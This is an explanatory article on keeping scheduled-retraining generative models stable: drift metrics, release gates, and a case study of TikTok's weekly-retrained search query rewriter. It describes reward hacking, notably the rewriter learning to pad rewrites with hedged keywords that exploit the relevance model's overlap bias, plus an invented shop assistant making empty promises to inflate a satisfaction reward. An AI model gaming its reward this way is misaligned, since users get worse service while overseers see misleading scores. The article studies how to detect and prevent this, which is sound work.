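# Keeping a generative model stable through months of scheduled retraining

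## How a deployed generative model is retrained on a schedule

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or code in response to a request (a prompt). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Many developers train a model, release it, and replace it some months later. Others keep training the model while people use it. They train it on new records of use every week, every day or every few hours, and each new version replaces the last.

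*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model at the food-delivery company Keeta that needed more than one round of training. Some failures appeared only after deployment, in situations that the model's own replies had created. The company also kept revising its rules, so a reply that was correct one month could be wrong the next.

Frequent retraining carries its own risk, because a version that starts from the previous one inherits the changes from the last round of training, including unwanted ones. A change too small to notice in one week can grow large over twenty, so developers need ways to notice such changes and judge which will last.

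### One cycle

All the examples in this section involve an invented online shop. Its chat assistant handles orders and returns, and the shop retrains it every Monday.

The version now serving customers is the *deployed model*. During the week, the shop logs each conversation and what the customer did next, such as pressing a "solved" button or writing again about the same problem. A program uses these records to give each reply a *reward*, a numerical score for how good it was. Training starts with a copy of the deployed model's weights and adjusts them to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable, which produces the *candidate*. The candidate must pass a fixed set of tests, the *release gate*, before it reaches any customer. If it passes, it becomes the deployed model, and the shop logs its conversations for the next round of training. If it fails, the old version stays in service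 for another week, and training for the next candidate starts from the old version's weights.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a retraining loop in use at Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. Its engineers collect billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from users' sessions, distil them into reward signals, update the weights, run the new version through test suites and deploy it, all in about five hours. This speed keeps the training data "on-policy", meaning that the data come from the version being trained or one close to it. Training on older data would correct replies that the model may no longer give, and Jackson and colleagues expect that to raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

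Regular retraining on fresh feedback is older than these products. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the AI company Anthropic was already updating its models roughly weekly on fresh feedback from paid crowdworkers who talked to the latest versions. To test whether the fresh data helped, they trained two models on datasets of equal size. One dataset contained only older comparisons, while the other also included comparisons gathered from the updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

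Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a new model in each round, on the old and new data together, rather than continuing to train the same weights. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar plan for Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each version's training starts from Meta's general-purpose model Llama 3.1, and the data carries forward the lessons of earlier versions. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes TikTok's search query rewriter, which instead starts each weekly run from the last deployed weights. Starting afresh removes an accidental quirk in the weights, unless the model's own replies have carried it into the training data. When the weights carry over, the quirk can reach the next version through either the weights or the data.

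### How feedback changes the weights

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces replies, something scores them, and training raises the probability of the replies that scored well. A program can do the scoring when the task has a checkable result, such as code that must pass a test. For most conversation no such check exists, so developers ask people to choose the better of two replies and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each reply a score $r$, and the gap between two scores corresponds to a probability:

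$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_B-r_A}}$$

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. For a two-point lead, it predicts about 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of replies that no person has read.

*Preference training* leaves out the separate score during the update itself. Training takes pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to favour the preferred one. In the most common method, direct preference optimization, the quantity that training lowers is

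$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\rho(\text{preferred})-\rho(\text{rejected})\,]\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the logarithm of how much more probable a reply has become than it was in a reference copy of the model, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula above, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the gap counts. Only the gap enters. Both replies may become less probable, and the result still counts as progress if the rejected one falls further. The probability that they lose goes to other replies, which nobody compared.

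### Measuring change in what the model produces

A generative model usually picks each token randomly, using probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The model's *output distribution* is the set of probabilities of each possible output for the prompts it receives. *Drift* is an unintended change in that distribution between versions.

Nobody can list every possible reply, so in practice people estimate a coarser distribution. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, send the same prompt many times in fresh sessions, sort the replies into a few outcome types and count them. The result can depend on the sorting rule. In one of their tests, a model rated a borrower's risk and explained the rating, and in some replies it opened with "High risk" before correcting this to medium, the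 right answer. The model was often wrong if judged by the opening label, but right every time if judged by the whole reply.

Suppose the shop runs its deployed model and its candidate once each on the same 100 customer messages. For each message, the assistant either answers, asks a question back, or hands the customer over to a human.

| Deployed model's outcome | Candidate answers | Candidate asks | Candidate hands over | Total |
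|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 54 | 6 | 10 | 70 |
| Asks | 5 | 12 | 3 | 20 |
| Hands over | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The deployed model's distribution is therefore 70%, 20% and 10%, and the candidate's is 60%, 20% and 20%.

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

$$\tfrac12\,(|0.60-0.70|+|0.20-0.20|+|0.20-0.10|)=0.10$$

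Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. A value of 0.10 means that a tenth of the probability has moved between outcomes.

*Kullback-Leibler divergence* weighs each change by its ratio. With $q$ for the candidate's shares and $p$ for the deployed model's, and logarithms to base 2,

$$\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{p_i}=0.60\log_2\frac{0.60}{0.70}+0.20\log_2\frac{0.20}{0.20}+0.20\log_2\frac{0.20}{0.10}\approx 0.067 \text{ bits}$$

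Swapping the two models gives a divergence of about 0.056 bits, so anyone reporting the figure should state the direction. The divergence is sensitive to rare outcomes because it depends on the ratio of each outcome's probabilities under the two models. If handovers had risen from 1% to 11% at the expense of answers, the total variation distance would still be 0.10, but the divergence would be about 0.25 bits. If the deployed model had never handed anyone over, the divergence would be infinite, which is a problem with small samples because they can miss rare outcomes.

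Training often uses the same divergence as a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Bai and colleagues subtracted 0.001 times the divergence from the reward. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

A third measure is the *share of prompts on which the two versions choose different outcomes*. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes it as a routine check after each update. In the table, the versions agree on 54 + 12 + 7 = 73 messages, so the share is 27%. The totals moved by only 10% because opposite changes cancel in them. Six messages changed from getting an answer to getting a question, and five changed the other way. The share is never smaller than the total variation distance between the totals, but it can be much larger.

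All three numbers depend only on the outcome types. Suppose that in the 54 cases where both versions answer, the deployed model gives customers 30 days to return an item and the candidate gives them 14. The table, the 0.10, the 0.067 and the 27% would not change, although 81 customers in 100 would now get a materially different response. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise scoring the correctness of answers as well. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives a real example in which both versions answer but only the older one is correct. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the open model Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu use the term "negative flip" for a prompt that the old version got right and the new one gets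 wrong. Flips can be common even when the average score improves. Across five updates of open models, the older version had solved between 121 and 296 of a set of short programming tasks, and the new version failed between 17 and 40 of those.

Splitting "answers" into "answers with 30 days" and "answers with 14 days" would reveal the shop's problem, but somebody would have to think of the split first. Developers therefore also track *stability metrics*, which measure the outputs separately from the reward, such as average length and entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. In the example, it rises from 1.16 to 1.37 bits because the candidate assigns less probability to its most common outcome.

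Two runs of the same version can also differ by chance. If the assistant answers a certain message 90% of the time and asks a question back 10% of the time, two runs will differ on that message 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore begins with a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model to show how much of an apparent shift is noise. The paper cites an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated runs of the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. The shop can't tell how much of its 27% is noise until it has run its deployed model twice and counted the disagreements.

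### What to compare a new version with

A candidate is best judged against the deployed version with a *paired comparison*, which scores both models on the same data at the same time and takes the difference. Pairing removes noise from the choice of prompts. In the shop's table, handovers rose by 10 percentage points. If each version had received its own random set of 100 messages, the standard error of that rise (the typical size of its chance error) would have been 5 points. With shared messages it is 3.9 points, because some messages need a human whichever version handles them.

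Comparing each model only with last week's cannot reveal slow accumulation. If replies grow by 2% a week, each weekly change may seem negligible, but after twenty weeks the replies are 49% longer. To catch this, a developer needs to compare every later version with a *fixed anchor*, which is either an old version of the model or a stored set of its outputs. Garcia-Lorite and Merino define both a distance from the previous period and a distance from the original baseline. The distance from an anchor also includes intended changes. After a year of new products and revised return rules, the assistant ought to differ from its first version, and someone has to work out how much of the difference is legitimate. Stored outputs become outdated faster than stored weights, because a developer can run an old model on today's prompts but has stored replies only to past prompts.

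Neither reference shows why live results change from one week to the next. If handovers jump from 10% to 18% in the week after a release, the new version may be worse, or a strike at the parcel carrier may have brought in more angry customers. A *concurrent control*, an unchanged model that serves part of the traffic in the same period, can separate the two explanations. If the control's handovers also reach 18%, the strike is the more likely cause. Nie and colleagues typically assign a random 10% of traffic to the new model and another 10% to the current one, and compare the two groups over a week. At Keeta, the control was the outside company's model that the new one was meant to replace.

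The choice of control determines which changes a comparison can reveal. If the control is always the last release, each comparison can show no difference even as small changes add up to a large one. Keeping an old model running as the control avoids this problem, but some customers then get a model that the developer believes is worse.

### Four kinds of unwanted change

*Reward-neutral drift* is drift that leaves the training reward roughly unchanged, so the reward can't be used to detect or correct it. The term comes from Wen and colleagues' account of TikTok's rewriter. Suppose that the shop accepts returns by post and at its branches, and customers are equally happy with either. The reward is then the same whichever option the model suggests, and chance variation in each week's log is enough to change how often it suggests each one. Over some months, the share of replies that suggest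 the post rises from 50% to 80%, which increases the shop's postage bill but leaves customer satisfaction unchanged.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines *reward hacking* as behaviour that maximizes the measured reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. Suppose the shop counts a problem as solved if the customer does not write again within an hour. Replies promising that a colleague will send an email tomorrow then score very well, because disappointed customers don't write back until the day after. Training makes such promises more and more common, so the reward rises steadily while fewer customers get help.

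A *one-off disturbance* is a deviation that disappears in later cycles without a repair. For example, a carrier's strike fills one week's log with complaints about late parcels, and the candidate model trained on that log apologises for late parcels even to people who asked about shoe sizes. The following logs are ordinary again, and the apologies disappear after another round or two of training.

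A *lasting regression* persists or grows in later versions until someone removes its cause. For example, a software update at the shop might stop the log from recording Spanish conversations. Later candidates would then train without them, and their Spanish replies would get worse each week until an engineer repaired the log. Few of the shop's customers write in Spanish, so the average score would hardly change.

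These categories can overlap, because two of them concern the reward and two concern time. The drift towards postal returns, for example, is also a lasting regression if it continues until someone intervenes. The distinction in time is the harder one to draw when the shop is deciding on a release. In their first week, the misplaced apologies and the poor Spanish are both just worse replies from a new candidate. The shop can learn which problem persists only from later versions, after it has made its release decision on Monday.

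## TikTok's search query rewriter: the weekly loop, its release gate and the verbosity failure

The meaning of a short TikTok search query can depend on the video the user has just watched. Someone who watches a carbonara recipe and then searches for "cream" probably wants to know whether the sauce needs it, but the word alone could also mean whipped cream or face cream. A *query rewriter* turns the short query into a fuller one, such as "carbonara sauce with or without cream", which the search engine can match more precisely against its videos.

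CoRe, TikTok's search query rewriter, is a 7-billion-parameter language model built on the open model Mistral. It takes a person's query and the last video they viewed, and writes a new query. When Wen and colleagues described CoRe in June 2026, TikTok had been retraining it every week for more than five months and used an automatic release gate to select which candidate models went live.

### A reward taken from the search engine

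TikTok scores each rewrite with the relevance model it already uses to rank search results. Given a query and a video, this model produces a number $s$ for how well they match. A third of $s$ comes from a text component and two thirds from a multimodal component.

A good rewrite should match the videos that people wanted. For each logged search, the training program therefore averages $s$ over three groups of videos: those that the person clicked ($S_{\text{pos}}$), those that appeared in the same session but got no response ($S_{\text{neg}}$), and five random ones ($S_{\text{rand}}$). Clicked videos count for more if they have a high click-through rate, and ignored videos count for more if people usually ignore them. Before any penalties, the reward has this form:

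$$r_{\text{base}}=\frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{\,1+\gamma}}{S_{\text{neg}}}\left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{\alpha_R},\qquad \gamma=0.1,\quad \alpha_R=0.05$$

If the average scores are 0.40 for clicked videos, 0.30 for ignored videos and 0.04 for random videos, the reward is about 1.37. Most of it comes from the ratio of clicked to ignored, 0.40/0.30. That ratio alone would give the same reward to a rewrite that scored 0.04 and 0.03, which matches neither group, so the formula includes a small exponent $\gamma$. When Wen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero, the average relevance of the search results fell by 0.71%. The last factor slightly increases the reward for scoring clicked videos above random ones, which matters when the search engine picks candidates from its whole collection.

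Wen and colleagues wanted the reward to resemble how the search engine would use the rewrite, so the formula multiplies its parts, as TikTok's ranking system does when it combines relevance scores. They found that training with a text-only relevance model halved the improvement in relevance. However, a reward taken from the relevance model inherits that model's biases, and training can exploit them.

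### From thirty rewrites to a candidate

For each logged search, the current rewriter produces 30 different rewrites and the relevance model scores them. The two best become preferred examples and the two worst become rejected ones, which gives up to four pairs. A filter then removes pairs whose scores are too close. Wen and colleagues generate many rewrites but train on only a few because, in their system, computing the weight updates takes more compute than generating such short texts.

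The initial training had four rounds of sampling and updating on four weeks of logs, which covered about 2.4 million searches. The share of test cases in which the rewrite scored higher than the person's own query rose from 47.6% for the untrained model to 58.9%. The weekly runs that followed are smaller, and each starts from the deployed model's weights and makes one pass through the pairs from one new week of logs.

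The choice of loss function (the quantity that training lowers) affected stability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can make both examples in a pair less probable, an effect that Wen and colleagues observed and call *joint suppression*. At the start of a comparison run, the preferred rewrites had an average log-probability of −20. After 10,000 steps, pure DPO had lowered it to −100, while a mixed loss had raised it to −10. For a rewrite of 20 tokens, the typical probability per token would be 37% at the start, 0.7% after pure DPO and 61% after the mixed loss. Wen and colleagues expect that, in a model retrained every week, joint suppression would eventually reduce the output to a few degenerate texts.

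The problem also occurs outside search. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) reproduced it in *Unintentional Unalignment* with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small open model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability. They attribute the effect to pairs of answers that have similar internal representations in the model. TikTok's pairs are probably like this, because the same model writes both answers to the same query.

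Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain why the DPO loss permits this. They prove that the same loss also follows from an optimization problem that penalizes moving away from the reference model only on the examples in the training pairs. Under a mild assumption, every optimal solution of that problem reduces the probability of each of those examples, including the preferred ones, to at most 37% of its original value. They propose a different loss that pulls harder on an example as its probability falls.

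TikTok instead adopted a mixture from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, who had found that models trained with DPO on large datasets could become repetitive. The mixture adds two terms to DPO, each with a tenth of its weight:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{DPO}} + 0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{BCO}} + 0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}$$

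The BCO term scores each example separately, pushing the preferred one above a threshold and the rejected one below it. The SFT (supervised fine-tuning) term raises the probability of the preferred example. The table below applies the formula to two invented outcomes, both starting from a log-probability of −20, with the threshold at zero and TikTok's setting of $\beta=0.1$.

| Contribution to the loss | Preferred −100, rejected −120 | Preferred −10, rejected −30 |
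|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BCO, weighted | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| SFT, weighted | 10.00 | 1.00 |

The gap is 20 in both columns, so DPO treats the outcomes as equally good. The added terms strongly favour the right-hand column.

The difference barely showed in the average reward, which was 1.89 for the model trained with pure DPO and 1.93 for the one trained with the mixed loss in a comparison of training methods. Wen and colleagues added both terms at the same time, so their test can't show how much each one contributed. Razin and colleagues found that a supervised term was only a partial remedy. In their main test, they used DPO to try to make Llama-3-8B refuse unsafe requests more often, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented this better than adding a supervised term.

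### The release gate

Each candidate trains on one week of logs and then goes through a paired comparison with the deployed model on the next week's logs. The gate calculates seven metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | The full reward, including the length penalty described below | Higher than the deployed model's |
| Clicked-video relevance | $S_{\text{pos}}$ | Higher than the deployed model's |
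| Random-video ratio | $S_{\text{pos}}/S_{\text{rand}}$ | Higher than the deployed model's |
| Top-10 entropy | How widely the model spreads probability over its ten likeliest next tokens | Within set bounds |
| Surprisal | Average negative log-probability per token of the model's own rewrites | Within set bounds |
| Average length | Tokens per rewrite | Within set bounds |
| Cut-off share | Share of rewrites that run into the limit of 30 tokens | Within set bounds |

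A candidate goes live only if it meets all seven conditions. Engineers get a record of each failed candidate so they can diagnose the problem. The gate released 16 of 20 candidates.

The first three metrics come from the reward formula, and the gate checks them separately because the total reward can rise while one part gets worse. In the example above, suppose a candidate's rewrites become less relevant to clicked videos, falling from 0.40 to 0.36, while their relevance to ignored videos falls further, from 0.30 to 0.25. The main reward rises from 1.37 to 1.45, even though the rewrites have moved away from what people wanted. The gate would hold this candidate because clicked-video relevance fell.

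The four stability metrics need no relevance scores. Entropy has to stay within a range because both very low and very high values are signs of trouble. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which point it had stopped exploring alternatives. Very high entropy goes with incoherent text. Surprisal is meant to catch a more drastic breakdown, in which the model assigns low probability to its own output. Wen and colleagues' published settings omit the bounds for all four metrics, so other developers would have to find their own.

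None of the stability metrics measures meaning. If a candidate model began to rewrite "cream" as "face cream" after a user watched cookery videos, the entropy and length of its rewrites could stay the same, and the gate could catch the mistake only through the relevance scores. *WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures such mistakes directly in a similar rewriter for WeChat's video search. A language model compares each rewrite with the person's next search and counts the cases where the rewrite fits their history but not what they want now.

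### How longer rewrites earned more reward

The gate includes stability metrics because of a case of reward hacking. Over several weeks, the rewriter's output slowly grew longer, and the share of rewrites that hit the 30-token limit rose sharply. Meanwhile, the reward-based metrics kept improving.

Wen and colleagues inspected the rewrites and found that the model had begun to hedge by adding clauses that named several things the person might have meant. In the carbonara example, a hedged rewrite might be "carbonara sauce with cream, or whipped cream dessert, or cream for dry skin". The relevance model had a mild bias towards overlapping words, so each extra keyword could raise the score of videos that mentioned it. The videos that people click in a session typically cover more subjects than the ones they ignore, so hedging raised $S_{\text{pos}}$ a little and left $S_{\text{neg}}$ almost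 unchanged.

Even a small gain in reward could reinforce hedging. If hedging raises $S_{\text{pos}}$ from 0.40 to 0.41 and leaves the other averages unchanged, the reward rises by about 3%. Training depends on how the 30 rewrites of one query rank against each other, so a 3% gain could lift a hedged rewrite into the top two. The next version of the model would then hedge more often, and its samples would supply the next week's preferred examples.

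The 30-token limit kept the reward from penalizing very long rewrites, when it should have discouraged them. The relevance model received only the text within the limit, because the live search engine would use only that part. Nothing in the reward depended on whether a rewrite was complete, so one that broke off in the middle of its third alternative could score as well as one that had finished.

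Separate evidence suggests that models that judge relevance are often biased towards word overlap. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open language models on passages that both people and the models had rated irrelevant to a query. They added one sentence to the start of each passage and asked for a new rating. A meaningless sentence listing the query's words raised some ratings. When the added sentence was the query itself, Gemma rated most of the irrelevant passages "perfectly relevant", while Mistral and Qwen were much more resistant. TikTok's relevance model is a different system, so these results make Wen and colleagues' explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

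Wen and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of when the episode happened, placing it both in a pilot deployment before the five-month record begins and some months into continuous training. The date affects how much credit the gate deserves. If the episode happened in the pilot, a monitor of output length detected the problem, and the developers then added the stability metrics to the release rule. The five-month record would then contain no example of the full gate stopping this kind of reward hacking.

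### A small penalty and its effect

The repair multiplies the reward by two factors, one for length and one for running into the limit:

$$r=r_{\text{base}}\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},1\right)^{0.05}\cdot 0.98^{\,c}$$

$L$ is the number of tokens in the rewrite, and $c$ is 1 if it hit the limit and 0 otherwise. A rewrite of up to 25 tokens loses nothing, one that finishes at 28 loses 0.6%, and one cut off at 30 loses 2.9%. A hedge that leads to a cut-off is now worthwhile only if it raises clicked-video relevance by more than about 2.6%. Hedging within 25 tokens still carries no penalty.

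To measure the effect, Wen and colleagues trained two candidates on the same week of logs, one with the penalty and one without, and tested both on the following week.

| Metric | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Clicked-video relevance | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Random-video ratio | 11.38 | 11.83 |
| Top-10 entropy | 0.441 | 0.508 |
| Surprisal | 0.218 | 0.254 |
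| Average length (tokens) | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Cut-off share | 0.82 | 0.38 |

Rewrites became 17% shorter, and the share cut off at the length limit fell by more than half. Nearly all of the shortening seems to come from rewrites that no longer hit the limit. If each cut-off rewrite counts as 30 tokens, the remaining ones averaged about 16 tokens without the penalty and 19 with it. More than a third of rewrites were still cut off.

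All three reward metrics rose, but the rise in the main reward is weak evidence of better rewrites. The gate's definition of that metric includes the penalty, which takes less from a candidate with fewer cut-offs. By the formula, the difference in cut-offs alone would raise the average by about 1.3%, which is as large as the observed gain. The other two metrics don't include the penalty, so their rise is better evidence.

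The 5% rise in clicked-video relevance is also slightly puzzling, because a candidate that hedges less should score lower if hedging had been increasing that number. Perhaps hedging helped at first and later crowded out useful words, or two training runs differ by this much by chance. The comparison has only one run of each kind. It is good evidence that the penalty reduced the length of rewrites without obvious harm, but it does not test the explanation for why they had grown.

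*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to multiply a score by a length penalty instead of subtracting one. Subtraction lets a useless answer improve its score simply by being short, whereas under multiplication an answer that earns nothing for quality still earns nothing. In the paper's experiments, subtracting a penalty lowered task performance at every strength tried, while multiplying by one let performance keep improving. The paper also advises against fixed length targets such as TikTok's 25 tokens, since hard mathematics problems need longer answers than easy ones. That objection matters less for search queries, which are short whatever their subject.

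TikTok's length penalty is mild compared with others. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions in a video. The model had learned to list many emotion words because each extra word was another chance to match the correct answer. One penalty its developers tried multiplies the reward by the length of the correct answer divided by the length of the model's answer. An answer twice as long as the correct one loses half its reward, whereas TikTok's length factor would take away 3.4%.

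Another option is to replace the reward. Ren and colleagues at WeChat give credit only when a rewrite exactly matches the query the person typed next, or when the model correctly leaves the original query alone. A hedged rewrite would earn nothing, because hardly anyone types such a query. They trained five versions from the same starting model to see whether extra signals would help. With exact matching alone, the model handled 70.4% of test searches correctly. Adding credit for similar meaning, for leading to videos the person later watched, or for a reward model's approval lowered this to between 46% and 51%.

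This result is evidence against rewards like TikTok's, but the test favoured exact matching because both judge rewrites by what people searched for next. Exact matching also gives no credit to good rewrites that use different words. A model can exploit it by leaving queries unchanged too often, since that is easier than finding the right rewrite. Ren and colleagues had to adjust the mix of training examples and the size of each reward to discourage this.

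### What happens when a rewrite is missing or wrong

A release gate that tests averages will let some bad rewrites through. After the initial training, about four in ten rewrites scored no higher than the user's original query. TikTok therefore uses rewrites only to supplement the ordinary search.

TikTok's search works in three stages. *Recall* collects possible videos, *rawrank* sorts them quickly, and *finerank* puts the best ones in their final order. At the recall stage, the rewrite adds videos to those the original query found. In both ranking stages, each video's score keeps its original factors and gains one for relevance to the rewrite.

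The rewriter also runs outside the live request. When someone searches after watching a video, the system produces a rewrite shortly afterwards and stores it under that query and video for the next matching search. More than 90% of the relevant searches find a stored rewrite, and the rest go through the ordinary ranking. If the rewriter fails completely, search keeps running at its earlier quality. Wen and colleagues report that this happened during several faults in the rewriter and its storage.

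The closest precedent they name is an earlier WeChat rewriter, described by Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *When & How to Write for Personalized Demand-aware Query Rewriting*. It runs the normal search and the rewriter at the same time, looks up stored results for the rewrite, removes those irrelevant to the original query, and merges the rest into the list of results. TikTok applies the same idea to ranking as well as recall.

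Wen and colleagues also tried replacing the original score with the rewrite's score in finerank. Some engagement measures improved, but more unsafe content got through, and when the model misunderstood what a person wanted, the original signal was no longer available to correct the ranking, so they kept the additive version. They launched it in finerank first and then in the other two stages. In live tests, each launch reduced how often people had to change their query and search again. These results cover only searches for which the rewriter produced a rewrite.

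Wen and colleagues argue that adding the rewriter this way is, in the limit, never worse than leaving it out. That holds when a rewrite is missing, but a wrong rewrite still changes the order of the results because its score enters the ranking alongside the original scores. Ren and colleagues give an example from WeChat, where ranking also keeps the original query. Someone who had been looking for the account of a particular city's education bureau searched for "education account". The comparison system ranked videos from that account first and second. The new system rewrote the query as "Education Bureau video account", and the account no longer appeared in the first six results.

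## TikTok's search query rewriter: twenty weeks of accepted and rejected updates

Over the five months that Wen and colleagues document, TikTok trained 20 weekly candidates for its query rewriter. The gate released 16 and held four, three because a stability metric was out of bounds and one because its main reward was lower than the deployed model's. The candidate usually scored slightly higher than the deployed model on the reward metrics and about the same on the stability metrics.

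Luck alone is unlikely to explain the 16 releases. If the candidate and the deployed model were always equally good, the main reward would rise in about half the weeks, and it would rise in 16 or more of the 20 weeks only 0.6% of the time. Retraining on fresh logs therefore seems to help. The weekly gains can't be summed to get a total improvement, however, because each test uses a different week's searches. Part of a candidate's lead may come from a better fit to what people are searching for that month, and that advantage fades as searches change.

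### Three held candidates with flat rewards

In the three weeks with stability violations, the reward metrics were flat while at least one stability metric moved. Wen and colleagues don't report which metric moved or how far. They interpret the pattern as reward-neutral drift on that week's data. This is plausible because the reward depends only on relevance scores, length above 25 tokens and cut-offs. For example, if one week's preferred rewrites share a few stock phrases, the model may start to favour those phrases, which would reduce its entropy without lowering the reward.

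The drift may have been neutral only on average, with rewrites improving for some searches and worsening for others. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) examined version updates of Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that performance changed reliably on 21% to 28% of the benchmark questions, although average accuracy rose only slightly.

Wen and colleagues also describe the drift as temporary, because it did not recur in the next week's retraining in any of the three cases. But each new run starts from the deployed weights, so the held candidate had no influence on its successor. The three clean follow-ups are evidence against a persistent fault in the logs or the training program, which would probably have affected the next candidate too. We can't tell from them whether the drift would have faded after a release, because the next candidate would then have started from the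 drifted weights.

Three cases are also very few. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give a formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. If an event could have happened on $n$ independent occasions and never did, the highest rate still compatible with the data is

$$\pi_u = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

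where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With three occasions, the limit is about 63%. Even if such drift recurred 63% of the time, three clean follow-ups in a row would still happen one time in twenty. To bring the limit below 10%, TikTok would need 29 held candidates with clean follow-ups, which would take almost four years at the current rate of three in 20 weeks.

The follow-ups also can't distinguish an effect of that week's data from random variation in training. Stability violations occurred in 15% of weeks. If they occurred at random, the next three weeks would all be clean about 61% of the time. Retraining on the held week's logs with a different random seed would help separate the two explanations, but Wen and colleagues report no such test.

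Nobody knows whether the three candidates would have harmed search, because TikTok never served them. TikTok runs two rewriting pipelines side by side, partly to make versions easier to compare, so it could have tested a candidate on a small share of traffic. Without such a test, the three holds can be counted as detected changes but not as prevented failures. Wen and colleagues consider the earlier verbosity failure stronger evidence for stability metrics.

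A needless hold does little harm, however. TikTok loses one week of training data, because the next run uses only newer logs. A strict gate could therefore be worthwhile even if most of its holds were false alarms.

### Would a reward-only gate have released them?

Wen and colleagues write that a gate with only reward metrics would have released all three candidates. This is hard to reconcile with their release rule, which requires all three reward metrics to "strictly improve". If "flat" reward metrics are ones that stayed the same or fell slightly, that rule alone would have held the candidates back.

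The claim can be true if "flat" means a very small gain on every metric, which is possible because the gains in ordinary weeks were small too. But such consistent gains are unlikely to be luck. If a candidate is exactly as good as the deployed model, each reward metric is equally likely to rise or fall by chance. The probability that all three rise is then one in eight if they vary independently, and one in two if they always move together. For three such candidates in a row, the probability is between 0.2% and 12.5%.

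So probably either the candidates had small real gains, which would mean the drift was not quite reward-neutral, or the gate allowed small losses, contrary to the stated rule. The nine weekly differences, three for each candidate, would show which explanation is right.

### The March upgrade of the relevance model

In early March, TikTok upgraded the relevance model that ranks its search results and also supplies the rewriter's reward. In that week's test, the candidate's main reward was about 0.07 higher than the deployed model's, while its random-video ratio (relevance to clicked videos divided by relevance to random ones) was about 0.6 lower. Adding the length penalty had raised the main reward by only 0.018. After the week of the upgrade, the weekly differences returned to their usual range.

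The two metrics can move in opposite directions because the random-video ratio has little weight in the main reward. In the length-penalty test, the ratio was close to 12, so a fall of 0.6 is about 5%. The main reward raises the ratio to the power of 0.05, so this fall lowers the reward by about 0.3%, which a better ratio of clicked to ignored videos can easily outweigh. The random-video ratio is also very sensitive to small changes in the scores of random videos, which average only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise of less than 0.002 in that average would lower the ratio by 0.6.

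Wen and colleagues attribute the disturbance to the gate scoring that week's candidate with the new relevance model after the candidate had trained against the old one. But the deployed model had also trained against the old one, and an equal change in both models' rewards would not have altered the difference between them. The new relevance model must therefore have changed their rewards by different amounts.

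A jump of 0.07 would be easier to understand if the candidate had already trained against the new relevance model and the deployed model had not, but that contradicts the published account. The jump would also make sense if the program had scored the deployed model before the upgrade and the candidate after it, though the comparison would then not have been properly paired.

According to Wen and colleagues, the gate kept working through the upgrade because "absolute drift cannot fool a paired comparison". This is true only if the drift affects both of the models being compared equally. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the effect of upgrading a judge by having old and new versions of three open language models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, mostly because of a general shift, but 37% of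 the proposals in its top 30% still changed. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of its top 30% changed. Some of this turnover is noise, since a judge's scores vary from run to run. Still, a new judge can change which of two items scores higher, and pairing doesn't prevent that.

TikTok could have separated the two effects by scoring both rewriters with both relevance models. The upgrade would explain the jump if the candidate led by 0.07 only under the new relevance model, and the candidate would explain it if the lead were the same under both.

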